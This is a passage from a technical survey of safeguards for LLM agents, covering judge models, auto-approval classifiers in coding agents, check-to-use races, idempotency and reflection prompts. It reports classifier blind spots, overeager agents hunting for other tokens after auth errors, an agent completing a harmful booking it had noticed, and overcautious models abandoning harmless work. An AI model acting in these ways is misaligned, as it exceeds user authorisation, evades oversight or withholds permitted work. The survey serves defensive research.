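PolicyGuard uses a general-purpose model as the judge, normally the same one that runs the agent. For each proposed write, the judge marks every item on the tool's checklist as met or not met, then passes the call or blocks it with a short explanation of what to do next. PolicyGuide, by the same researchers, also intervenes between writes. It compiles the policy into a graph of steps. After each customer message, a verifier finds the first unfinished step and gives the agent instructions for it. Ordinary code, rather than either model, keeps track of the position in the graph.

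With GPT-5.4 in both roles and GPT-4.1 as the customer, the shares of tasks solved in all four runs were:

| Safeguard | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuard's gain on airline tasks came entirely from those in which the agent should refuse, where success rose from 75.0% to 100%. Success stayed at 19.2% on tasks that required a change. When the agent reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, the overall gain was 4 points instead of 12.

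The Telecom results support JevAct's approach of checking more than writes. More than half of the telecom policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with under 5% in the other two domains, and a check on writes comes too late to enforce most of them. On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, an agent with the full PolicyGuide system solved 67.5% in all four runs, while one with only the graph in its prompt solved 32.5%. The retail gain isn't statistically significant. Kang and colleagues tested only one user simulator, so we don't know whether their Telecom gain would disappear with a different one, as JevAct's did.

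PolicyGuide's verifier costs about $0.40 per conversation. PolicyGuard added about one cent per airline task, but it also added a delay of 13 seconds with GPT-5.4 and 45 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, as the judge nearly eliminated the delay but halved the gain.

Kang and colleagues describe several of PolicyGuard's errors. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge rejected a customer's "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because it wasn't the single word "yes". The agent solved that task in all four runs without the judge, but only once with it. In another case, the judge accepted the agent's claim that a gift card could cover a fare difference. The card's balance was too low, which a few lines of code could have caught, and only the tool's own check prevented the payment.

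### Guards trained for the task

A developer can also train a judge specifically to recognize unsafe actions. In ToolSafe, Kang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a guard that assesses each step and gives the agent feedback. The guard looks for unsafe actions in general, not for breaches of a company's written policy.

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps updating the safeguard after deployment. After every task, the system revises its written safety rules, stored experience and permissions. It also periodically retrains the guard, penalizing missed dangers more than blocked safe actions. The agent's own model never changes, but retraining the guard means the whole system isn't gradient-free.

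They tested it on 1,024 tasks, many of which included attacks through malicious tools, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent. A fixed guard lowered the share of runs with an unsafe outcome from 74.7% to 28.1%. The full system lowered it to 14.0% and raised task success from 26.8% with the fixed guard to 76.1%. Most of the improvement over the fixed guard came from the written material, since without retraining the guard, the unsafe share was 18.0% and task success was 75.2%.

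The system learns from the benchmark's pass-or-fail result for each finished task. Companies rarely have such a result, especially after a silent failure, so these results probably overstate how well the method would work in ordinary use.

### Automatic approval in coding agents

The largest deployments of model judges are in coding agents, where they replace the permission prompts that users had stopped reading. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules allow read-only tools and edits to files inside the project, which version control can usually undo. A classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

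This classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results because attackers can hide instructions in them. As a result, the classifier can't check whether the agent found a job number in a query or made it up. A version that saw only the tool calls missed fewer dangers but blocked actions that users had plainly requested, much as PolicyGuard's judge did without the dialogue.

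OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex normally runs inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only the actions that would reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review, and the reviewer denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of these and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

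Both companies published error rates from their own tests:

| Product | Ordinary actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | 17% of 52 real overeager actions; 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
| Codex Auto-review | 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox | 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions; 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |

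An *overeager* action pursues the user's goal by means the user didn't authorize. Anthropic's examples include an agent that hits an authentication error and searches for other tokens, which is how the PocketOS deletion began. The two products' miss rates aren't comparable, because one comes from real incidents and the other from invented ones. Anthropic's 17% miss rate represents about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

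In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Judges are supposed to be useful because they can infer what the user wanted, but the classifier failed most often at this.

If dangerous actions are rare, most blocks would be false alarms, as with Althoubi's command checker. For example, if one in 1,000 actions were dangerous, then at Anthropic's error rates the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous actions in every 100,000, but also block about 400 harmless ones. This is tolerable because the agent normally only has to try again after a false block. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials.

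Anthropic later gave its classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Auto mode blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands in the experiment where paid testers rejected 13.6%. On attacks designed with the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

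Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much less favorable figures from a test on 128 deliberately ambiguous system-administration requests. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions, many of them because the agent made the change by editing a project file, which the classifier never reviews. The test used hard cases, so the 81% is weak evidence about ordinary work. But the test does show a gap in what triggers a review, because a configuration file edit is easy to undo in the repository, but its effects may not be reversible once another program has acted on it. Codex has a similar limit, since OpenAI states that Auto-review does not run for routine actions that the sandbox already allows.

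## When the state changes between the check and the action

An action can pass every check and still do harm, because the facts behind the approval may change before the action takes effect. This is a *check-to-use race*. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) described it for language-model agents, which often read something in one step and act on it in a later one. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average gap of 6.51 seconds between looking at the screen and acting in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. If a person has to approve the action, the gap may last hours. τ-bench can't reveal this problem because only the agent changes the database during a conversation.

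Suppose an agent that manages a company's data reads the record of a *snapshot*, a saved copy of a dataset, and sees that the snapshot has passed validation. It therefore proposes to promote the snapshot so that other programs will use it. The record has a version number, currently 17, that goes up with every edit. Before the promotion runs, another program edits the record, which raises the version to 18. If the edit adds an audit note, the promotion is still safe, but if it records a failed validation, the promotion would put bad data into use.

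### Three checks at the moment of writing

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three checks for this situation:

- A *global check* blocks the action if anything in the system has changed since the agent read the record.
- A *version check* blocks it if this particular record has changed.
- A *condition check* ignores versions and blocks the action if the facts that make it safe no longer hold.

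| Change before the promotion | Global check | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation (version 18) | Block | Block | Block |
| Someone adds an audit note (version 18) | Block | Block | Allow |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere (version stays 17) | Block | Allow | Allow |

The check must happen in the same step as the write. In a database, a condition check can be part of the update command itself:

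```
update snapshots set promoted = true
where id = 7
  and validation = 'passed' and integrity = 'ok'
  and policy = 'allowed'    and promoted = false
```

The database tests the conditions and changes the record as a single operation, so no other edit to that record can happen in between. If any condition is false, the command changes nothing. A version check would replace the conditions after the `id` with `version = 17`.

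### How the checks performed

Zheng and colleagues used sixteen operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file and granting someone access. They recorded 3,456 proposals from three small open models and replayed them under each check, first in a simulator and then on PostgreSQL. None of the three checks allowed an unsafe write under the declared conditions, as long as the harness tracked the version.

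They also ran 3,520 scripted trials per safeguard on PostgreSQL. The script always proposed the right action for what the agent had seen, and in most trials a second program made a change at the worst possible moment.

| Safeguard | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check, then a separate write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Global check | 0% | 100% |
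| Version check | 0% | 80% |
| Condition check | 0% | 0% |

These percentages depend on the mix of trials. Of the 3,520 trials, 1,600 included a harmful change, so a rate of 45.5% means every harmful change led to an unsafe write. Another 1,600 included a harmless change, and 1,280 of those edited the record itself, which accounts for the version check's 80%. The version check would block far fewer writes in a system where most edits affect other records.

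Tests that force a change between the check and the write also overstate how often a separate check usually fails. When sixteen programs made mostly harmful changes at random times and the agent paused for 0.3 seconds before acting, 66.0% of unchecked writes were unsafe. A check followed by a separate write failed in at most 0.2% of attempts in any of the random-timing tests, because it read the record again just before writing. A developer who can't build the check into a tool can get most of the protection the same way, though the gap between the last read and the write will be longer with a remote service than with a local database. A slow judge, such as PolicyGuard's with its 13-second delay, should finish before this last read.

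False blocks can stop most of the work in a busy system. When sixteen programs were making changes, 70% of which were harmless, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the condition check, 33.5% with the version check and 3.5% with the global check.

A screen has no version number to compare, so Su and colleagues trained a small model to monitor it while the agent reasons and to discard a pending click if its target has disappeared or something covers it. The model also interrupts outdated reasoning and decides when the agent should look at the screen again. The success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2% on web tasks with changing pages, while the main benefit on OSWorld was less wasted time.

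### Why the harness should record the version

A version check depends on an accurate record of which version the agent read. If the model supplies the number in its proposal, the number may be wrong. Suppose the model read version 17 but writes 18. If the snapshot then fails validation and its version becomes 18, the numbers match, so the check passes and the database promotes the bad snapshot.

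In Zheng and colleagues' replay, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the harness relied on the version number the model supplied, compared with none when the harness stored the number at the time of the read. Phi-4-mini caused all of these failures. It gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. Larger models copied the number more reliably, but the harness already has it from the read and can save it directly.

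### Dangers outside the declared conditions

The condition check scored perfectly partly because the same researchers wrote both the conditions and the harmful changes. They also tested five hazards that the conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that expires after the agent reads it. The condition check missed all five in every trial. The global and version checks caught three, because those hazards changed the record. A version check can therefore protect against hazards that nobody has listed, which may justify its false blocks when an action is irreversible.

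The other two hazards left the record unchanged. In one, an agent deletes a file that no program uses, but another program starts to use it just before the deletion. The list of programs using the file is in a different table, so the file's record stays the same. Zheng and colleagues added a search of that table to the delete command. This worked if the new entry was already saved, but failed in all 100 trials where the other program was still saving it when the deletion began. They fixed this by making both programs lock the file's record first, so that one had to wait for the other.

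The same difficulty arises when the relevant facts are in different systems. In *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. The refund is still allowed if the limit falls to £90, but not if it falls to £50. When a version changes, their system checks the conditions again rather than abandoning the refund. When they changed the limit after that check, a final test of the order's version alone let the refund through in all 100 repeats, because the order had not changed. Also testing the policy's version stopped it every time. The experiment was scripted and involved no language model, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

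Two actions can also invalidate each other, like the flight and hotel that together exceeded a budget. Peng and Wu (2026) point out in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* that one action may use up the budget while a person is deciding whether to approve the other. The system must either reserve the money during the wait or check the budget again after the person answers.

### Whether agents notice the change

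A model's stated confidence cannot replace a check. Zheng and colleagues measured how well this confidence separated safe proposals from unsafe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were between 0.41 and 0.57 for the three models, and 0.49 and 0.53 for two larger ones. This is unsurprising, since the models could not see the changes that made their proposals unsafe.

An agent may not recheck the state before acting, even when it can. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing a clinic's location after Claude Opus 5 had read it but before the model booked an appointment. The model succeeded in none of 16 tasks without help, two when the confirmation page reminded it to check and linked to the record, and 15 when the page showed the current location. But in an insurance task where the payment limit changed, the same model rechecked without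 help and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one of ten right without help and nine when the approval page showed the current policy. Since the same model may recheck in one task but not in another, it is safer for the harness to display the current value.

The information an agent receives after a block also affects whether it retries the write. In a replay of 1,839 blocks where no retry could be safe, agents tried the same write again 48.2% of the time when they received only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 26.6% when they received the current record, to 5.2% when the notice also explained that a safety condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition. Zheng and colleagues tested only small models in this replay, and Llama-3.2-3B accounted for many of the retries.

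### When a successful write looks like a failure

The opposite mistake happens when an action takes effect but the agent receives an error. Suppose an agent charges a customer and the payment goes through, but the reply gets lost. The agent sees a timeout, just as it would if the request had never arrived. If the agent tries again, the customer pays twice, but if it gives up after a request that did fail, the customer never pays.

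In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) propose checking whether a request took effect before retrying it. After an ambiguous error, the harness waits briefly and reads the affected record. It reports success if the intended result is there and resends the request if it is missing. If the outcome is still unclear, the harness waits and checks again, up to a limit. The check must cover the whole result, because a customer's record might exist without the required status.

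Their harness also gives each request an *idempotency key*, a label that stays the same when the harness resends the request. A service that supports these keys carries out each request only once and answers any repeat with the original result.

They tested the method with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice. The simulator introduced timeouts after successful actions, delayed updates, partly completed actions and conflicting edits. At the highest fault rates, the share of runs with a duplicate action fell from 72% with the baseline agent to 20% with the method in the first task, and from 76% to 20% in the second. Each setting had 25 runs. The comparison favors the method because the baseline agent was instructed to retry without checking.

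In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for one that also retried and 58% for the baseline. The difference between the first two may be due to chance, but checking mattered more than retrying.

### Requests that arrive late

Strong models already check before they retry. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 simulated runs with instructions to perform each action exactly once. The six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs when a reply was lost, but in 56% when the first request was delayed and 74% when the network delivered one request twice. In the delayed case, the agent looks for the result, finds nothing and sends the request again before the original arrives.

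Li proves that checking alone can't guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once unless the delay has a known limit. If the first request is lost for good, an agent that always completes the task must eventually resend it, say after five minutes. If the request is instead delayed by ten minutes, the agent sees the same thing for the first five minutes as it would if the request were lost, so it resends the request and both take effect. In tests with delays of up to two hours, waiting as long as an hour before the check still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

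An idempotency key solves the problem because the original and the repeat carry the same label. When Li let every write tool that needed a key accept one, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it on the retry, such as by adding `-retry1`. As with version numbers, the harness should store the key rather than leave it to the agent. It should also avoid retrying automatically without a key. Such retries lowered the share of runs with every action done exactly once from 72% to 50%, because they repeated requests before the model could check.

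Duplicates are often silent failures. In 90% of the runs that produced one, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

Idempotency keys prevent duplicates, but they may leave it unclear whether an action happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed a harness after an action took effect but before the harness recorded it. With keys but no check of the target system afterwards, no actions were duplicated, but the harness could not determine the outcome in any of 100 trials. With the check, it determined the outcome in all 100. The full system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. Its median delay was 91 milliseconds longer on one of the two test machines, which is small compared with the seconds a model may take to respond.

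A tool's label can also wrongly suggest that a retry is safe. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) examines a `write_file` tool whose MCP label marks it as safe to repeat. An agent writes `AO` to a file, the write stalls, and a retry succeeds. The agent then replaces the text with `B-EXPANDED`. When the stalled write resumes, it overwrites the first two characters, leaving `AOEXPANDED` in the file.

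## Making the agent reflect just before it acts

The checks described so far examine an action after the model has proposed it. Targeted reflection is meant to improve the proposal itself by reminding the model of the relevant rules just before it acts. It requires no user involvement and no changes to the tools, but the model can still break a rule after being reminded of it.

### How SABER inserts a reminder

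An airline agent receives its policy only at the start. Dozens of messages and tool results may follow before it changes a booking, and language models tend to neglect material in the middle of a long input. According to Cuadron and colleagues, agents then often write tool calls that are correctly formed but break the rules. SABER's auxiliary model therefore writes a short summary of the system instructions and tool constraints and inserts it just before the state-changing action.

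SABER inserts the summary into the main model's reasoning, the text the model writes for itself before it answers. The model then continues as though it had written the summary itself. Some models don't let developers edit this text, so for those SABER adds the summary as a written thought in the style of ReAct, a 2022 method in which an agent alternates between thoughts and actions.

Suppose a passenger wants compensation for a delayed flight but doesn't want to change the trip. τ-bench's airline policy lets the agent send a certificate for a delay only after changing or cancelling the reservation, but this clause sits among sections on bookings, changes, cancellations, refunds and baggage. If, after a long conversation, the main model is about to call `send_certificate` for $150, the auxiliary model could insert "A certificate for a delay requires a changed or cancelled reservation. Has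 that happened?" The main model would then note that the passenger wants no change and explain why it can't send a certificate. The clause is easy to miss, and in one such task the benchmark's original reference outcome included the $150 certificate until Cuadron and colleagues corrected it.

The auxiliary model has to pick the right clause. If it summarizes the refund rules instead, or drops an exception, the main model gets a prominent but misleading reminder. A developer with only a few write tools could avoid this risk by hand-writing a reminder for each.

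### Reminder, extra computation or new evidence

Reflection raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate on the corrected airline tasks from 58.0% to 68.0%, but the increase doesn't show why reflection helped. A pause before an action can remind the model of a rule, give it more computation by letting it write more text before it answers, or supply new evidence, such as a fresh copy of the reservation. SABER's summary provides a reminder and some extra computation, but no new facts about the reservation.

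In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) tried to separate the effect of a reminder's content from the effect of stopping to think. Their agents worked in a command-line environment on the Terminal-Bench benchmark. In a typical failure, an agent starts a server, confirms that it responds and ends its turn, and the server shuts down with the agent's session. Agarwal and Jain wrote short instructions for such situations. In this case, when the agent tries to finish, the harness tells it to relaunch the server in a separate session and test it again with a later command.

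The researchers compared these instructions with generic ones on 14 tasks, with two attempts per task, using a mid-priced version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In 24 of the 28 attempts, they could check automatically whether the agent had taken the recommended step.

| What the agent received | Took the recommended step | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 of 24 | 11 of 28 |
| Specific instructions | 22 of 24 | 17 of 28 |
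| Generic review text at the same moments | 13 of 24 | 10 of 28 |
| An instruction to verify the result, on every task | 14 of 24 | 11 of 28 |
| An instruction to reconsider the solution, on every task | 12 of 24 | 12 of 28 |

Interrupting the agent at the right moment made almost no difference unless the interruption included instructions on what to do. This matches JevAct's placebo test with GPT-4.1, but not the one with gpt-oss-120b, where a second attempt alone helped as much as the real gate.

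The difference in passes between the specific and generic text could still be due to chance (p = 0.061), but the effect on the agent's behavior is much clearer. Agarwal and Jain wrote the instructions after studying failures on the same pool of tasks, so the test doesn't show that the instructions would work on new tasks. Two of the rules block a command instead of giving advice. Agarwal and Jain also co-founded the company that develops the software they tested.

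On the full set of 87 tasks, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 solved 73.6% in both attempts with instructions and 64.4% without. The share solved at least once barely changed, from 86.2% to 87.4%. This is consistent with reminders helping an agent do reliably what it can already do some of the time. However, this model's broad instructions fired on 81 of the 87 tasks and raised the cost by 47.7%, while a narrower set for the mid-priced model fired on 15 tasks and raised the cost by 0.9%.

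### Whether models can correct themselves

Early reflection methods had the model criticize its work after an attempt. In Self-Refine (2023), a model writes an answer, criticizes it and rewrites it. In Reflexion (2023), an agent writes down lessons from its attempts and reads them on later tries. Neither method helps much if the first attempt has already done damage that is hard to reverse, such as deleting a database.

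There was also doubt about whether models could find their own mistakes at all. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. Some earlier reported gains had depended on feedback based on the correct answers.

Tests on newer models give more mixed results. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to answer questions, then review and revise their answers without outside help. The models improved most on logic puzzles where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy, for example, rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. But on a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy did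 not improve overall.

By analogy, reflection should work best when the agent has the necessary facts and can check its action against a clear rule, such as whether a basic economy ticket can be changed. It should work less well when the agent has to judge what a passenger meant by an ambiguous request, because rereading the request gives it no firmer evidence.

Reasoning models already review their answers before they respond, but they rarely change them. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight such models on mathematics problems. Over 90% of their reflections kept the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This suggests that more thinking adds little once a model has settled on an answer, though many of the answers they kept were already correct. Stronger models may also have less to gain from reflection. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old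 Write?* (2026) cites a study in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors than stronger ones, whose errors were deeper.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, moved the criticism earlier, to after the agent has made a plan but before it starts to carry it out. They warn that aimless criticism at this stage can introduce new errors, so they gave the reviewing model a list of common planning mistakes. To make the list, they had the agent attempt each practice task three times and had a model compare the successes with the failures. After some manual editing, the list contained three kinds of mistake: not checking an answer against every condition in the task, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading a source too superficially. PreFlect outperformed Reflexion and Self-Refine with the same tools, but the tests mostly involved finding information, so they provide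 little evidence about actions such as bookings or deletions.

### Anthropic's "think" tool

In March 2025, Anthropic's *The "think" tool* described a simple way to add computation in the middle of a task. The model can call a tool named `think` and pass it a thought, which is added to the log. The call gets no new information and changes nothing in the database, but it gives the model room to reason about a tool's result before the next call. At the time, Claude did most of its extended thinking before it began to respond, and so before it had seen any tool results.

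Anthropic tested the tool on τ-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the airline tasks, the tool raised the single-run success rate from 37.0% to 57.0% when the prompt also included worked examples of how to reason about customers' requests. Without the examples, it helped much less, about as much as extended thinking. On the retail tasks, where the policy is simpler, the tool alone raised the rate from 78.3% to 81.2%. On SWE-bench, a similar tool improved performance by 1.6% on average.

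It is unclear how much of the airline result came from the tool and how much from the examples, because Anthropic did not report a test with the examples alone. The examples could have worked partly as a reminder, showing the model which facts to collect and how to break a rule into steps. That would fit Agarwal and Jain's finding that the content of an instruction matters more than the pause.

Anthropic found no benefit when a task needed only one tool call or several independent ones, or when there were few rules to follow. In December 2025 it added a note recommending extended thinking over a separate tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved and offered similar benefits. So a developer using a current model probably doesn't need the tool, but examples of how to apply a difficult policy may still be useful.

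### Knowing a risk and acting on it

Reminders would be pointless if models didn't understand the risks in the first place. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested this in 328 situations, mostly with models from 2024. In one situation, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. Each model faced the same situation in three forms:

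- When the researchers described it in general terms and asked whether it was risky, models said yes more than 98% of the time.
- When they showed the model a full record of the agent's steps, it recognized the risk 78.2% of the time on average.
- When the model was itself the agent and had to choose what to do next, it acted safely only 13.3% of the time on average.

The gap is this large partly because of how the test was designed. Tang and colleagues kept only situations in which an agent had already done something risky, so the 13.3% doesn't apply to ordinary work. A model that always answered "yes" would also have scored perfectly on the first two tests, because every situation was risky.

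Telling the agents to follow safety guidelines raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of safe behavior from 18.3% to 55.2%. The rate rose to 79.6% when a separate call to the same model reviewed each proposed action, using a general description of the situation. GPT-4o-mini gained much less from the guidelines (8.5% to 26.8%) but reached 71.6% with the review. So a model can catch risks as a reviewer that it misses as an agent, even when the agent has been told to follow safety guidelines.

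*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied the gap in newer models and included harmless versions of each task to measure excessive caution. Its agents operated a web browser. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another shows that the session is in a 40 °C hot tub. Neither page warns about the conflict, so the agent has to connect the two facts.

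Open-weight models and several large models from Chinese companies went ahead with the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. Yet when Zhou and colleagues showed some of these models the same pages and asked whether to proceed, those with thinking switched on said to stop in 90% to 97% of harmful tasks and only 9% to 15% of harmless ones. In at least four-fifths of its harmful runs, one version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash even wrote down the conflict in its reasoning during the task, then confirmed the booking anyway.

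Anthropic's and OpenAI's models largely avoided the harm, with rates of 3.6% or less, but often sacrificed legitimate work. Claude Opus 5.5 made none of the harmful bookings and completed 78.4% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 83.6% of the harmless bookings at low effort but only 24.2% at high effort, mostly because it repeated itself until it ran out of steps. A safety reminder would prevent little additional harm in these models and could make them more hesitant.

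### Asking at the last moment

Zhou and colleagues also tested reflection just before the agent acts. They replayed runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash up to the page where the next click would confirm the booking. One copy of the agent then continued as normal, while the other first had to say whether the action should go ahead. The table shows how often the agent made the harmful booking without the question and with it.

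| Where the agent had seen the fact about the person | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| On the page in front of it | 88% → 71% | 64% → 37% |
| In an earlier email | 93–94% → 92–94% | 81–82% → 77–78% |
| All harmful tasks | 91.8% → 86.4% | 75.9% → 64.4% |

The question helped when the decisive fact was on the page but made almost no difference when it was in the email. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the agent no longer took the email into account when it made the booking. This may be partly because the harness sent the model only the current screenshot and the two before it, and dropped the model's earlier reasoning. In the spa example, the agent opened the email at step 2 and reached the final page at step 6. By then the email was no longer in its input, so the agent could not have used it without going back, however well it reviewed the booking.

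A standing instruction worked better than the last-minute question. Zhou and colleagues added a request to the system prompt to check, before each action, whether anything on the current or earlier screens made it unsafe. The rate of harmful bookings dropped from 77.6% to 55.5% with thinking off and from 50.0% to 28.3% with thinking on, but the agent also completed 3 to 5 percentage points fewer of the harmless tasks. The instruction may have worked better because it applied while the agent was still reading the email. When the user instead stated the danger in one sentence, the rates were 7.4% with thinking off and 2.1% with thinking on, but this requires someone to know the danger beforehand.

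The placement of a warning matters too. With thinking on, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the harmful booking in 16.4% of runs when the requester's warning appeared in an email on the screen, and in 1.9% when the user's instruction quoted the same sentence. The format may not fully explain the difference, because the model may have taken the quotation as a sign that the user was worried. Still, a harness that operates a browser should probably give its reminders as text in the conversation.

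According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), instructions given at the start lose their effect over long sessions, so the coding agent OpenDev adds short reminders just before the model's next turn. It presents them as messages from the user because the model is more likely to respond to those. Eight conditions trigger a reminder, including taking five or more read actions in a row, repeating a denied tool call, and trying to finish with items still on the to-do list.

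### When the agent has the facts wrong

Reminding an agent of a rule can help if it has neglected the rule, but not if it has a false belief about the state. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who claimed to have Gold status when the records showed a regular member. Without a reminder, the agent believed the claim and issued compensation. Reminding it to rely on the verified records helped. If the reminder had said only that compensation depends on membership status, the agent could have checked the rule against the customer's claim and made the same mistake.

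In one system, a second model keeps notes on the task, including facts from tool results, and decides at each step whether to send the agent a reminder. The most useful reminders often came just before a state-changing call. With Claude Opus 4.6 keeping the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on τ²-bench rose from 55.0% to 61.8%. Some of that gain may have come from Opus 4.6 being the stronger model. When Opus 4.6 was also the agent, its success rate rose by only 2.5 points, from 66.2% to 68.7%, and didn't change on the airline tasks. Each task ran only once, so the smaller gain could be due to chance.

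The notes seem to matter most on tasks where verified facts decide the outcome. Without the notes, the second model could base its advice only on the last few messages. In that setup, Sonnet's success rate fell from 68% to 62% on the airline tasks, a difference of three tasks out of 50, but rose from 55.3% to 66.7% on the telecom tasks, a larger gain than with the notes.

Asking an agent to state its plan has the same weakness as asking it to reconsider, because the plan reflects what the agent already believes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an instruction to list all intended writes before making any of them. With GPT-5.4, the share of tasks with unwanted side effects fell from 18.3% to 13.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. An instruction to stop and ask before risky writes lowered it to 5.2%. But this instruction also cut the share of tasks in which the agent reached its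 goal from 95.7% to 79.1%, so some of the improvement probably came from the agent doing less. Two other models showed the same pattern, except that listing the writes produced a statistically significant reduction for one of them, Qwen 3.5 Plus.

Outside checks can supply evidence that reflection lacks. In *Safety Sidecar* (Wang, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent reviews its code before releasing it, using examples of earlier repairs. External programs then check the code and determine whether it is released and whether it is saved as a new example. Across four models, the share of secure solutions rose by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points, and the reflection added 3.2 seconds. The gain can't be credited to reflection alone, because the checking programs could detect flaws that the model missed.

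For a booking agent, the simplest source of new evidence is the database. Before a write, the harness can fetch the current record and place it next to the relevant clause. In Kadu and colleagues' clinic test, showing the agent the current location worked far better than prompting it to check. If only the user knows the missing fact, such as which of two trips to cancel, the agent still has to ask.

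## Cleaning the agent's context

Unlike a reminder, which adds text, context cleaning removes it, in the hope that the model will use the rest better. It also saves money, because the harness resends the history at every step. But no one knows in advance what the agent will need, so the harness may remove something useful.

### How a long history leads to errors

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions, such as an arithmetic problem, into small pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. The 15 models averaged about 90% with the whole instruction and 65% with the pieces. Models often guessed the missing details, answered too early and then kept building on the wrong answer. Their best runs were only slightly worse than with the whole instruction. The main change was a wider gap between good and bad runs,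 which hurts pass^k most.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but tests from 2026 found related failures. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the simulated user changes the request partway through, so an agent that relies on the earlier version gets the task wrong. Accuracy was up to roughly 30% lower than when the user made a single complete request. On coding tasks, GPT-5.1 and several other agents used up their limit of 100 tool calls.

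Early errors also tend to persist. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models, including the older GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, in conversations with eight programming requests. Depending on the model, previously working behavior broke in 40% to 73% of tasks, and later turns rarely restored it.

The evidence on distant rules is less direct. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites a study by Gamage in which agents broke prohibitions more often as the conversation grew longer. In Chen's own tests, which used much shorter histories, seven current models never broke a rule that was still in their context.

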